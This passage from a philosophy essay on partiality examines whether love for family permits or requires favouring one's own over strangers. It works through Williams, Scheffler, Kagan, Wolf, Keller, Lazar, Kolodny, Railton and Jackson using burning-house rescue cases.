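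The example shows that love should have some moral limits, but Wolf can agree, because she defends only a willingness to violate the impartial view in some cases. Stealing a kidney takes something that belongs to the victim, whereas a man who swims to his wife instead of the five strangers takes nothing that belongs to them. A woman could sensibly want a husband who would never steal a kidney for her but would save her rather than the five.

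### Judging the thought and judging the act

Williams often cared less about whether a theory gave the right answer than about how it got there. In his example of Jim, a traveller in South America, Jim must either shoot one villager or stand by while twenty die, and Williams supposed that the utilitarian was right to say that Jim should shoot. He objected to the utilitarian's reasoning, which gives no weight in itself to the fact that Jim would be the one doing the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Williams stresses that critics misread the case when they treat it as a counterexample to utilitarian verdicts.

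Suppose three husbands are in Fried's situation. The first sees his wife and dives in. The second dives in because he has satisfied himself that morality allows it. The third tosses a coin, which favors his wife. All three save her, so someone who asks only whether it was permissible to save her will judge all three cases the same way. Williams's remark is about the difference between the first two men.

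Someone who judges only whether the husband acted rightly may also overlook the stranger. Callcut asks whether the stranger's life means nothing to a man who dives in without a second thought, and whether that is acceptable. Williams need not say that it is, because he treated ordinary impartiality as one ethical consideration among many and denied that a moral claim disappears when something else outweighs it. The encyclopedia article gives the example of an officer who beats drowning people away from an overloaded lifeboat. Even if he was right to do it, it would be obtuse to tell him not to give it a second thought. Likewise, the husband may be right to save his wife and still have good reason to be haunted by the stranger.

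Williams's argument also does not support the view that the man is required to save his wife. If he dived in because husbands have a duty to rescue their wives, he would again have one thought too many, and his wife would probably be no happier with that motive than if he had saved her because it was permissible.

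## Is favouring family required, allowed, or a reason outside morality?

Williams's remark concerns how the husband thinks. Someone judging what he did must still decide whether favouring one's own family is allowed or required, and people who agree that Godwin was wrong about the fire disagree about this. Samuel Scheffler argues that it is allowed. On the common-sense view, a parent must save her child. Susan Wolf argues that a person can have good reason to stand by her family even where morality forbids it.

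### A permission with a price

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) proposes an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own concerns a limited extra weight against the overall good. On his view, a person is not always required to do what would have the best results overall, judged impartially, though he finds it very plausible that she is always permitted to.

He rejects a cruder permission that would require a person to produce the best results half the time and let her do whatever she liked the other half. This would split her into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, with nothing to restrain the egoist. It would also not allow a mother to favour her child in a house fire that happened while she was required to produce the best results.

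Scheffler therefore ties the permission to what the best outcome would cost the person who has to bring it about. She may choose a worse outcome as long as

shortfall ≤ M × cost,

where the shortfall is how much worse her choice is than the best one available, the cost is what she herself would lose by choosing the best one, and M is the extra weight she may give to her own losses.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each death is a loss of 100, counting everyone it affects, and that 40 of the 100 lost in the daughter's death would fall on the mother. If M is 5, the mother may choose an outcome that is worse overall by up to 5 × 40, or 200. With one stranger in the other room, neither outcome is worse and she may save either child. With two strangers, saving her daughter is worse by 100, which she may accept. With three it is worse by 200, which is exactly the limit. With four it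 is worse by 300, and she must save the strangers instead.

Scheffler gives no value for M and calls the mathematical precision "wholly artificial". He also leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never demand them, whatever is at stake for others. A mother could say that losing a child is such a sacrifice, in which case she would not be obliged to leave the room for any number of strangers.

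M multiplies the mother's loss, not the value of her daughter's life. If the mother could count her daughter's full 100 five times, as in the calculation about Godwin's fire, she could save her daughter over five strangers instead of three. Scheffler's permission also shrinks when the parent has less to lose. A distant father who would lose only 10 could accept a shortfall of 50, so he would have to let his daughter die if two strangers were in the other room. It seems odd that her prospects would depend on how much he would miss her. Scheffler could avoid this by understanding a person's interests broadly. Lange notes that the term can cover only self-concern and desires, or also goods such as valuable relationships. On the broader reading, the father has a lot at stake whatever he feels.

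Shelly Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, thought Scheffler's wording was garbled and proposed a cleaner rule, under which the losses to others must not exceed M times the person's own. Scheffler later adopted much the same rule. It has the same structure as the original, but M must be one higher to give the same answer, so the limit of three strangers now requires an M of 6.

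Kagan's deeper complaint is that Scheffler never explains why morality should grant the permission. Scheffler argues that people care about their own projects and attachments far more than an impartial observer would, and that a moral theory can reasonably reflect this by not requiring them always to do what is best. Kagan replies that people's usual failure to promote the general good is no reason to excuse them from it, and that arguing this way leads quickly to egoism. He suggests two better defences, though he is not sure that either would work. Perhaps a demand that people lack the motivation to meet cannot be a moral requirement, or perhaps close relationships are valuable enough for morality to leave room for them. The second defence at least gives a mother a better reason than human nature does, because it explains why the permission should cover her daughter and not just anything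 she happens to want.

### Would the same permission let her kill?

Scheffler's formula considers how much people lose but not who causes the loss, so, as Kagan saw, it would permit people to do harm as well as allow it. Most of us think we need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Kagan argues that if M is high enough to let a person keep the money, it is also high enough to let him kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Likewise, if the mother may leave three strangers to die to save her daughter, the formula also lets her lock three strangers in a burning corridor to keep the smoke out of her daughter's room.

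Ordinary morality avoids this result by forbidding people to kill the innocent, even to prevent more killings. Scheffler could not easily adopt that prohibition, because he had argued that nobody has a good explanation of why a person may not commit one murder to prevent several.

He answers Kagan in an essay added to the 1994 edition of his book, pointing out that the sacrifice differs between the two cases even though $10,000 is at stake in both. A man who kills his uncle gets the money along with horror, self-loathing and the risk of prison, so he gives up very little by leaving his uncle alone. A man who pays to save a stranger simply loses his savings.

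This deals with most nephews but not with the mother, since she loses her daughter if she refuses to kill. Suppose killing would cost her 15 in guilt and horror. Refusing then costs her 25 on balance, so she may accept a shortfall of 125. Locking two strangers in the corridor would make the outcome worse by 115, so she may still do it. Scheffler himself raises the case of a person who feels no qualms and would have even more freedom to kill.

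He therefore adds that other people lose more than Kagan's example suggests. It would be catastrophic if people routinely killed others to pursue their own aims, whereas it is merely bad that people seldom spend large sums to save strangers. But no single killing causes that catastrophe, so the point supports a general rule against killing for one's own ends better than a judgment about each killing.

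Scheffler eventually offers a "no-harm" version of the prerogative, which lets a person give her own interests extra weight provided she does not harm others in pursuit of a less than optimal result. The mother may run past the three strangers but may not lock them in. He had once thought this version unstable, because whatever makes harming worse than failing to help in these cases seemed to make it worse in all cases, which would bring back the prohibition he could not explain. He later changed his mind, on the grounds that prohibitions on harming are easier to teach and obey than duties to prevent harm. That is a reason to forbid harming, but not every failure to help, among acts that fall short of the best. It is not a reason to forbid a harm that would produce the best result.

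This shows that the no-harm version is consistent. Scheffler claims only that the prerogative can take this form, and leaves open why it should. His position still permits a person to kill one stranger if that is the only way to save two. Many people who would let the mother run past the strangers could not accept this.

### What a permission leaves out

Suppose a father can save either his daughter or two strangers, and he saves the strangers. On Scheffler's view he has done nothing wrong, because a person may always bring about the best outcome. His act is even supererogatory on this view, or good beyond what duty requires, because he gave up something of his own. But many people would say that he did something terrible to his daughter.

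With a larger M, the father may do more for his daughter, but he is still not required to save her. If M were 1,000, he would be allowed to save her over four hundred strangers, but he would still do no wrong by saving two strangers instead.

A person can also decline to use a permission to protect his own interests, which makes sense when only his interests are at stake. But when the daughter dies, only 40 of the 100 lost is her father's loss. Most of the rest is hers, and he cannot give it up on her behalf. If a neighbour had rescued her, she could have resented her father for leaving her in a way that a stranger's child he left behind could not. The common-sense explanation is that he owed it to her to come.

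The two views also treat personal sacrifice in opposite ways. Lange observes that people expect a parent to sacrifice more for her child than for a stranger. She might have to risk her life to save her child from drowning in a river, but not to save someone else. Under the prerogative, a greater risk gives her more freedom not to attempt the rescue. Someone who believes only in the prerogative can say that it would be good of a mother to jump in, and perhaps that a mother who did not was cold, but not that she failed in a duty if the danger to her was serious enough.

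Scheffler saw part of this problem. In a footnote he suggests that when people make promises or voluntarily take on special obligations, they ordinarily give up the right to put their own interests before those of the people they are bound to. They could then neglect such an obligation only to bring about a better overall outcome. With this proviso, a mother who chose to have a child must save her over one stranger, and must take risks to do so. The father who leaves his daughter to save two strangers still does nothing wrong, because the outcome is better. The proviso also places no duty on a grown daughter who finds her mother in the burning room, since she did not choose to have a mother.

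So anyone who thinks the father wronged his daughter has to appeal to a duty that can hold even when breaking it would do more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on special obligations compares such duties to promises, which most people think they may not break just because breaking them would do slightly more good.

Such a duty presumably has a limit, which may differ from the limit of the permission. Perhaps a parent must save her child if one or two strangers would die as a result, may save her if ten would, and must leave her if a thousand would. This combination of a duty and a wider permission probably fits most people's judgments better than either alone, but it is hard to explain. Kagan describes the difficulty in discussing Thomas Nagel, who thought that a person's own reasons can outweigh the general good. That would explain why a person may favour his own interests,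 but not why he may sacrifice them. David Heyd can explain this freedom because he thought that the two kinds of reason cannot be compared in strength, but Kagan objects that Heyd then cannot explain why anyone must save a life when doing so requires almost no sacrifice.

This difficulty is not serious for the view that favouring family is a duty. Someone who thinks a father must save his daughter over two strangers does not need to explain how he could be free to leave her. The difficulty matters in intermediate cases, where ten strangers would die and the parent supposedly may save either the child or the strangers.

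### Can love give a reason to do wrong?

Wolf's "Morality and Partiality" (1992) begins from the idea that all persons equally deserve well-being and respect, and distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from it. Extreme impartialists think we must act with equal concern for everyone, so a mother's special care for her child is acceptable only if it serves everybody. Moderate impartialists think we need only keep to standards that any reasonable person could accept, which leave plenty of room for families and friends. Godwin was an extreme impartialist in 1793. Wolf prefers moderate impartialism as an account of what morality requires. A review of her essays in *Times Higher Education* quotes her as saying that we must do something for the world "but not everything".

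A moderate impartialist can allow a mother to save her daughter from the burning house, at least when only one stranger is in the other room. Wolf is interested in cases where acting out of love means doing more than even moderate impartialism allows. She describes a woman who could hide her son from the police after he has committed a crime. He will suffer terribly if they catch him, but an innocent man will go to prison in his place if they don't.

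Moderate impartialism forbids the mother to hide her son, because no reasonable person in the innocent man's position could accept a standard that allowed it. Wolf agrees that doing so would be morally wrong, but asks why that should decide the matter for a woman whose life and identity are bound up with her son's. On her view, a mother who understands this and hides him anyway need not be weak, confused or wicked. Some criminal codes excuse close relatives who shelter a fugitive, but the mother would face the same question whatever the law was.

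Raising M would not turn Scheffler's position into Wolf's. If M were high enough to cover the mother, hiding her son would be permissible, and she could tell the innocent man that she had done nothing wrong. On Wolf's view, he would still have his full complaint against her.

Wolf claims that the mother can be reasonable in treating the moral verdict as less than final. This is stronger than the claim that she has some reason to hide her son, which almost nobody denies, since even Godwin would count his suffering as a reason. The example supports Wolf's claim, because few readers would think that a mother who hid her son had simply made an error in reasoning. It does not show that, all things considered, she ought to hide him. Nothing in Wolf's argument implies that another mother who loved her son just as much would be making a mistake if she turned him in.

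Some consequentialists use this idea to defend their theory, because its extreme demands look less threatening if morality is only one consideration among several. On this defence, apparent moral worries about consequentialism might really be "worries about morality", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on impartiality borrows from the philosopher David Brink. The article doubts that the defence is a good one, since most consequentialists did not mean to offer a theory that people could easily override. This objection has less force against Wolf, because conflicts with a moderate morality should be rare. But they will not be trivial, because people seldom do serious wrong for things they hardly care about. A morality that gives way to deep attachments therefore fails to protect other people when they most need it.

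The argument is also hard to confine to mothers. A gang member's life may be bound up with his gang, and a policeman's with his unit. If either hides a guilty colleague and lets an innocent man go to prison, his reasons have the same form as the mother's. Wolf could answer that a mother's love is worth more than loyalty to a gang. That is plausible, but Wolf would have to explain why without relying on the moral badness of gangs. Otherwise, moral judgments would again determine which attachments may override morality.

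Another objection is that Wolf finds a conflict between love and morality only because she defines morality narrowly. *Wolfs Conception of Morality*, a blog post about the essay, criticizes her for treating morality as a method for settling conflicts of interest that sets "a minimum standard of tolerable behavior". It argues that moral questions start earlier, with what people's interests are and who they are to each other. On this broader view, a mother's bond with her son is itself a moral matter, and she is caught between two moral claims.

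Both sides describe the mother as torn between her son and a stranger who will suffer for his crime, but they disagree about whether hiding her son could be morally right. If loyalty is a moral reason, it could sometimes be the stronger one, and hiding him would then be right. Wolf rules this out. Her view fits this case better if we think the mother should never be able to tell the innocent man that she treated him rightly. The broader conception, which counts loyalty as a moral reason, better fits the case of the daughter in the fire, whose father seems to have wronged her and not merely ignored a personal reason.

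The entries below show what each position implies about the burning house, where nobody has committed a crime and the mother only has to choose a room. The entries for Scheffler use the invented figures above and leave out his proviso about voluntary obligations.

| Position | Daughter or one stranger | Daughter or four strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Scheffler's prerogative | She may save either | She must save the strangers |
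| Common-sense duty | She must save her daughter | She must, or at least may, save her daughter, with no agreed number at which this stops |
| Wolf | Morality lets her save her daughter | If morality forbids saving her daughter, doing so is wrong, but she may still have good reason to do it |

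## What gives a relationship its moral weight?

A father who leaves his daughter in a fire to save two strangers seems to wrong her, but it is hard to say why unless being her father gives him a duty that he does not owe to everyone. In 1982 Scheffler had offered only a permission to favour one's own. In "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997) he tried to explain the duty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on special obligations lays out his argument in three steps:

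1. We have good reason to value some of our relationships non-instrumentally, meaning for their own sake and not only for what they bring us.
2. To value a relationship in this way is, in part, to see it as a source of special obligations to the other person.
3. So we have good reason to see ourselves as having special obligations.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Suppose a man says he values his friendship with Ann for its own sake, but when she is in hospital he gives her wish for a visitor the same weight as a stranger's. We would suspect that he values having company and not the friendship. Scheffler concludes that a sceptic about special obligations must deny that we have good reason to value our relationships, and few people would deny that.

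People can value a relationship without having good reason to. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, cite Scheffler's own example of a wife who thinks she must honour her relationship with an abusive husband, though the marriage gives her no such obligation. Conversely, a distant father may have good reason to value his tie to his daughter and not value it. Under the agent-centred prerogative, the less he would miss her, the less freedom he had to save her over others. On Scheffler's 1997 account, his indifference does not change what he owes her.

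Scheffler calls the reasons that come from relationships "presumptively decisive", meaning they settle what to do unless something outweighs them. He gives no scale for judging when that happens.

Scheffler also leaves it unclear what counts as a relationship. The encyclopedia article describes a hypothetical reading group that enrols everyone on the west side of town and expects members to attend. The meetings would benefit you and the other members, so you apparently have reason to value belonging. Yet you let no one down by staying at home. Scheffler could reply that you have no relationship with these neighbours until you attend. That sounds right, but he would then need to explain how attending creates one.

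### Ties nobody chose

In 1997, Scheffler answered two objections that he had stated in his lecture *Families, Nations, and Strangers* (1994). He describes one of them, the voluntarist objection, as a complaint on behalf of the person who is supposed to have the duty. According to the voluntarist, nobody can have special responsibilities without having done something to acquire them. On this view, making a promise can create such responsibilities but being someone's sister cannot, because children can neither choose nor give up their ties to parents and siblings.

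Some voluntarists try to explain family duties by treating the acceptance of benefits as a kind of consent, since a child accepts food and shelter for eighteen years. But A. John Simmons argued that silence counts as consent only if a person knows that the occasion calls for consent, knows what refusing would involve, and could refuse without extreme hardship. A toddler being fed meets none of these conditions. A strict voluntarist therefore has to say that a grown woman owes her mother no more than she owes any other elderly woman.

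Hardly anyone thinks that people must choose all their duties, including the duty to warn a stranger that her drink is poisoned. Voluntarists therefore have to explain why extra duties must be chosen, and their best explanation is that these duties can demand so much. Scheffler's account limits this burden but does not remove it, because an unchosen tie creates duties only if the person has reason to value it. A daughter with a kind but exhausting mother may still give up years of her life to provide care that she did not choose to take on. That burden seems to be a good reason to limit what she owes, but not to conclude that she owes nothing.

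### People left outside

The distributive objection is that giving relationships moral weight is unfair to people outside them. Scheffler imagines three people, A, B and C, who have no ties and owe one another the same. Then A and B join what he calls the In Group, and each must now put the other's interests ahead of C's, while C still owes A and B as much as before. As Brighouse and Swift put it in *Legitimate Parental Partiality*, people in such relationships benefit twice, because they enjoy the relationship and also have claims on each other that outsiders lack.

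Voluntarists see the duty to help one's friends as a burden, whereas the distributive objection is based on seeing the chance to help them as a luxury. Choosing one's ties therefore does not answer the distributive objection, since C, who is outside the relationship, is just as badly off if A and B joined it freely.

Suppose two children are trapped in a burning house and a rescuer can save only one. A parent saves their own child, and a stranger tosses a coin. If each child's parent is the rescuer in a quarter of such fires and a stranger is the rescuer in the other half, each child's chance of being saved is 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/2), or one half. If the second child is an orphan, strangers are the rescuers in three quarters of the fires. The first child's chance rises to 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2), or five eighths, and the orphan's falls to three eighths. Compared with every rescuer tossing a coin, partiality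 does not lower the average chance of children with parents, but it does lower the orphan's.

One reply, which goes back to W. D. Ross, is that having a sister adds to what I owe without reducing what I owe to strangers. This works well for money and time, since I can look after my sister and still give to charity, but it works badly when a rescuer can save only one person from a burning house and, as Lange notes, the stranger is never the one saved.

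Another reply, similar to Hooker's defence, is that close relationships could not survive without partiality. As Scheffler saw, this may explain why morality permits people to commit to putting each other first, but not why they must keep that commitment at an outsider's expense. We also usually think that parents owe their children special care whether or not they have committed to it.

Brighouse and Swift accept that family life produces unfairness, and ask which kinds of partiality it needs. They think parents may read bedtime stories to their children even if this gives them an advantage over other children, but that family life does not need elite private schooling. They also treat family relationships as goods whose distribution is the state's concern. On their approach, the orphan's real complaint in the fire case seems to be against a society that left him without a family, not against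 the mother who ran to her own child. That seems the best reply available, though it does not get him rescued.

Abizadeh and Gilabert deny that equality and special obligations conflict at all, because relationships matter as part of the well-being of people who all have equal worth. Scheffler thinks the conflict is real and that we can only look for a reasonable accommodation. In the burning house case, they would probably largely agree about what to do, but they would disagree about whether the mother, in saving her daughter, had set equality aside or followed one of the duties that equality supports.

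### The chooser, the tie, or the person loved

Keller's *Partiality* (2013) distinguishes three views of what grounds special obligations. In his example, which Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* repeats, two houses are on fire, with your parents in one and two strangers in the other. You save your parents, and someone asks why. On the projects view, the answer is "because they are *my* parents"; on the relationships view, it is "because they are my *parents*"; and on the individuals view, it is "because they are Mike and Jean."

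The projects view comes from Williams's idea that certain commitments give a person's life its point. It easily explains why a mother may save her daughter but has trouble explaining why she must. If playing the drums is your project, you may practise instead of doing something more useful, but you do nothing wrong by selling the drums. Scheffler (2004), in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, pointed out that ignoring the reasons a relationship gives you is wrong in a way that ignoring the reasons a project gives you is not.

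Sarah Stroud replies that some projects are joint, and a person who walks out on one lets the other party down, as a pianist would by quitting in the middle of a duet. This explains marriages and friendships well, but an infant has not joined a project. Two parents who set out together to raise a child may owe it to each other to see it through, so a father who abandons the child may wrong the mother. But he also wrongs the child, and the parents' joint project does not explain that.

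The relationships view fits the way people talk, since they usually accept "because she's my mother" as a complete answer. Scheffler's 1997 argument is one version, and Niko Kolodny has developed another based on shared history. He compares a traveller helped along the road by many different people with one who gets the same help from a single companion. The first owes each helper thanks and perhaps a favour in return, while the second has an open-ended reason to care about his companion.

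Brewer-Davis, in a paper on shared history, agrees with Kolodny about the travellers but thinks he never explains why it matters that the help came from one person. She also thinks his account cannot settle harder cases. Kolodny denies that pirates owe one another loyalty, because their joint history consists of wronging other people. But suppose one pirate nursed another through scurvy, and the second carved the first a peg leg. By Kolodny's own reasoning, they now seem to owe each other some loyalty. Brewer-Davis proposes that long dealings between two people connect their minds, because each keeps influencing the other, and that this connection gives their history its weight.

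Critics also complain that the relationships view makes the rescuer attend to the wrong thing. If your friend and a stranger are drowning, your reason for saving your friend is surely not that his death would end the friendship. Kolodny's defenders can say that valuing a friendship consists largely of caring about the friend, so a rescuer moved by the friendship is thinking about the friend. This is a convincing account of the rescuer's thoughts, but it leaves open whether the friend or the friendship justifies the choice.

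Diane Jeske holds that the relationship itself grounds the duty, whether or not it is valuable. She therefore does not have to explain, as Scheffler must, how a value gives rise to a duty. But the mere fact that two people are related in some way does not seem to give them a reason for any particular act. I need to know that my friend is ill or lonely before I know what the friendship gives me reason to do. Her view also makes it harder to explain why a long and intimate but cruel relationship creates no duties.

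On the individuals view, a mother saves her daughter because of who the daughter is, which is the kind of motive the wife in Williams's example hoped for. But the child in the other room is just as valuable. Keller answers that a parent's care is a special good that a child cannot get from anyone else, so the child's value gives her parent reasons that it does not give a passer-by. This explains everyday care, such as reading bedtime stories, better than it explains rescue, because a child saved from a fire gains her life whether her mother or a stranger carries her out. Keller might say that having a mother who would come for you is itself a special good, but then the good lies in the mother's readiness to save her child, which exists before any fire, and the rescue only confirms it.

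Several philosophers, including Errol Lord and Jörg Löschke, combine the two views. They say that the reason to save someone comes from the person who is about to die, and that a relationship with that person makes the reason stronger. The relationship is the multiplier from the calculation about Godwin's fire. This account fits rescue, because everyone has some reason to save anyone, but it doesn't fit loyalty, because we have no general reason to be loyal to strangers and so a relationship has nothing to strengthen. Defenders of the combined view must also explain why relationships strengthen reasons, which is much the same question that Scheffler and Kolodny face.

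### Duties that outrun the benefits

Many defenders of special obligations justify them by arguing that relationships make our lives better and that we could not have these relationships without accepting the obligations. Lazar (2016), in *The Justification of Associative Duties*, calls this the dominant view and argues that it gets the obligations wrong.

Lazar gives the example of a parent whose infant son is inside a house that a bushfire is starting to engulf. The risk is so high that nobody would have to take it for a stranger's child, but Lazar thinks the parent may have to take it. The duty can't rest on what the relationship adds to the parent's own life, because the relationship is only one part of the good in that life, and nobody has to risk their whole life to protect one part of it. If the duty rested instead on what the relationship does for the son, a grown son who rejected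 his father and no longer wanted anything from him would release him from it, and Lazar thinks a son cannot do that.

The welfare view also makes the strength of our duties depend on how many people are in the relationship. If a relationship adds 10 units of welfare to each member's life, a marriage of three people produces 30 and a marriage of two produces 20, so the three would have stronger duties to one another. With enough citizens, even a tiny benefit to each would make our duties to our compatriots outweigh our duties to our children.

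Lazar's remaining objections concern the idea that duties exist to bring about good relationships. Love is essential to a romance, but it is implausible that we have a duty to feel it. It also seems wrong to betray one friend to stop someone else from betraying two, even though two friendships would survive instead of one. And loyalty sometimes puts a relationship at risk. If your best friend's father, whom she adores, is involved in crimes that endanger her, Lazar thinks you may owe it to her to tell the police, even if you know she will hate you for it.

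A defender of the welfare view could answer this last case by saying that the duty protects the friend's welfare, not the friendship. She would have more trouble with the father whose son has rejected him, unless she says that his duty lapses. Some people will say that, particularly if the son is forty and has meant the rejection for years. The argument from numbers is harder to answer, since it follows from adding up benefits, as the view recommends.

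Lazar's alternative is that the proper response to a valuable thing is sometimes to protect, honour or celebrate it rather than to produce more of it, and that the right response can depend on who is responding. It is appropriate for me to honour my mother because of what we have been to each other, but that gives you no reason to honour her. This fits well with Scheffler's 1997 argument that the duty is part of valuing a relationship, not a means of getting more relationships. Lazar's account does less to show which relationships call for which response.

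### Five people in the other room

Suppose a rescuer has to choose between saving a stranger and saving one of the people below. The entries show whether each ground gives the rescuer an extra reason to save that person.

| Who is in the room | The rescuer's projects | The relationship | The individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological child he has never met | No, unless he has been looking for her | No, since they have no history | Little, since he has never been a parent to her |
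| Adopted child | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estranged cousin | No | Perhaps, from the years before the quarrel | Little |
| Abusive parent | Only if she hopes to repair the tie | No on Scheffler's version, less clear on Jeske's | Little or none |
| Friend of one week | Probably not | A little | A little |

All three grounds favour the adopted child, so none of them requires a genetic tie. If the adoption took place yesterday, though, the new parents have no history with the child, and Kolodny's account gives them almost no reason to favour her. Yet most people would think they owe her as much as any parents owe a child, apparently because they have taken responsibility for her.

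People disagree more about the biological child. Many would feel that the man at the door has some special reason to save her, but the three grounds do little to support that feeling. David Archard's causal theory supports it better. He holds that people who cause a child to exist must make sure somebody looks after her properly, though they may do this by finding adoptive parents. (He admits that he has to say which causes count, since a landlord who rents a couple their flat also helps to bring their child into existence.) But if the man's child already has good parents, he has arguably met this obligation, and it is unclear that he owes her any more at the fire than he owes the stranger.

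The accounts largely agree that a daughter owes an abusive father nothing special, though she still has the ordinary duty to save him if the other room is empty. Scheffler's account runs into difficulty when the father is the rescuer. If neither of them has reason to value such a bad relationship, the father seems to have no special obligation to save her, which would mean that his abuse had released him from it. Kolodny can avoid this result because he thinks hurtful encounters call for guilt and reparation from the person who did the hurting, so the father's history gives him more reason to save her. Scheffler could also say that the father has reason to value the relationship he ought to have had with her, but it is odd for a duty to come from a relationship they never had.

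The estranged cousin's and the new friend's claims on the rescuer are matters of degree. A week of friendship would perhaps break a tie, but almost nobody would think it justified leaving two strangers behind. For a voluntarist, it ought to matter a good deal that the rescuer chose the friend and not the cousin. But if the cousin and the rescuer grew up in the same house, the cousin may still have the better claim.

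### What the word "child" brings with it

A parent who gives "She is my child" as a reason is usually relying on at least four facts: the parent conceived the child, has spent years with her, is the person she depends on, and has accepted responsibility for her. Other relationships have some of these features without the rest. A sperm donor has only the genetic tie. Adoptive parents on the first day have accepted responsibility for a child who depends on them, but they share no history or genes with her. A grandmother may have a genetic tie and years of shared history without ever having been in charge. A babysitter has accepted responsibility for one evening, during which the child depends on her completely.

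Philosophers who agree about the mother in version B may therefore be relying on different facts. The difference would show if the hospital had switched the two nine-year-olds at birth, so that she had raised one and given birth to the other. Her projects, the shared history, the dependence and the accepted responsibility all favour the girl she raised. Only the genetic tie and Archard's causal theory favour the other girl, so anyone who still thinks the mother should hesitate must think that one of those matters on its own.

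## Can a consequentialist put their own child first?

Scheffler, Kolodny and Keller disagree about why "she is my child" matters, but they all think it matters in its own right. A consequentialist who counts everyone's good equally cannot agree, but can still look for other reasons why parents should put their own children first. Philosophers have proposed several since the 1980s. Some philosophers keep the rule that an act is right only if no alternative would have better results, and change their account of how people should think or feel, while others change the rule.

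Version B is too easy a test because, with one child behind each door, the simple rule lets the mother save either. Suppose instead that two nine-year-old strangers are behind the other door. All three children have the same chance of survival, and the fire will happen only once. If the mother saves her daughter, one more child dies than if she saves the strangers, so saving her daughter is wrong under the simple rule. A defender of the mother can argue that the act was permissible, or concede that it was wrong and offer an excuse, meaning a reason not to blame her.

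### Railton's two husbands

Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes a husband, John, who takes great care of his wife, Anne. When a friend admires this, John explains that people should help when they are in a specially good position to, that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does, and that his affection for her makes it no great burden. His explanation is decent and probably true, but Anne might be hurt to hear it. Like the wife in Williams's example, she might have hoped that her husband's reasons would be more directly about her.

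Juan is attentive to his wife Linda. When a friend remarks on it, he answers that he loves her and even likes her. He gives a moral justification only when the friend asks about needier people. He says that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who had the most need. He also grants that a person can't always put family first. Juan would live differently if he thought his marriage was morally indefensible, but he does not look after Linda to improve the world.

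Railton uses the two men to separate a decision procedure from a criterion of rightness. Subjective consequentialism is the procedure of trying, at every choice, to work out which act would most promote the good, and then doing it. Objective consequentialism is the criterion that an act is right if it would in fact most promote the good, however the person came to choose it. A sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading a life that meets the criterion, but not to any particular way of making decisions. John follows the procedure at home and loses things he himself would count as valuable. Juan, if we fill in the details, is a sophisticated consequentialist.

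Railton compares a consequentialist who puts his family first to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A professional advises the player to think less about winning and more about the play, so he learns to love tennis for its own sake and plays better. He would have dropped this approach if it hadn't helped him win, but he doesn't have to hide that goal from himself or think about it on court.

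This answers one version of the complaint that consequentialism is bad for the people we love. Michael Smith describes that version in *Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (2009): if many people acted to maximise everyone's good, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would be worse off. Railton can accept this and conclude that people should not always try to maximise the good.

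In Railton's example, Juan and Linda are married but live apart during the week, and they normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip to see her. The fare would have paid for Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that the well would do more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage, and that Juan knows this. He concludes that the trip is wrong. But to send the money instead, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might then become cynical and self-centred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a devoted Juan does 900 units of good over his life, after subtracting 50 for trips like this one, while a more detached Juan makes no such trips but does only 700. Juan ought then to have the devoted character, because it does more good overall, even though it leads him to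 act wrongly this week.

Railton's argument applies in the same way to the mother in the fire. If she saves her daughter, she acts wrongly, but perhaps from the best character she could have had. Railton adds that calling an act wrong is different from blaming the person who did it, and that "wrong" here means only that she could have done something better. So he can excuse her, but he cannot call her act permissible.

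The philosopher James Griffin would go further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on impartiality quotes his view that moral norms are "cut to fit agents like us", so morality cannot require what lies outside normal human motivation. If few mothers could bring themselves to leave a daughter in a fire, Griffin's view seems to imply that a mother who saves her daughter does nothing wrong. Railton can resist this because he counts an act as available to a person if she would succeed in doing it if she tried, and the mother could reach the other door. Railton's test seems better, since under Griffin's a deep enough prejudice would release a person from the duties it stops him from carrying out.

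On Railton's account, a father who leaves his daughter to save two strangers does the right thing. But Railton suspects that a man who could stay at home and write a cheque to charity while his wife was in anguish would be too distant or too righteous to appeal to us, and that suspicion is much stronger in the father's case.

Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* that Railton has misplaced the problem. He treats it as a problem about motives, so he moves the commitment to the good from what Juan thinks about to what Juan would do if the facts were different. Cocking and Oakley reply that relationships differ partly in the conditions that govern them, and the conditions governing a consequentialist's relationships stay the same whatever he is thinking about. For example, a student might visit a patient every week as part of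 a course, and stop when the course ends. She may be fond of the patient and never think about the course at his bedside, but he would be mistaken to think of her as a friend.

Railton replies that nearly every commitment depends on something, and that critics must show that Juan's particular conditions would ruin his marriage. That is reasonable, since many people would want a spouse who would leave them if they became cruel. But that condition depends on how the spouse behaves, whereas Juan's could fail through no fault of Linda's, for example if a famine meant that he could do more good by being less devoted to her. Cocking and Oakley therefore seem right that this is not marriage or friendship as most people understand it. Their objection matters less at the fire, because Railton's mother runs to her daughter. The daughter would have more reason to worry in the years beforehand, if her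 mother were asking whether so much devotion was for the best.

### The family as one part of a crowd

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson thought Railton's criterion gave people too little guidance. In "Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection" (1991), he imagines Jill, a doctor who can give a patient one of three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −1,000, drug A has an expected value of about 90, while B and C each have an expected value of −450 (half of 100 plus half of −1,000). On Railton's criterion, the right act is to give whichever drug is the cure. Jackson thinks Jill ought to give drug A, although she knows one of the others would have a better result.

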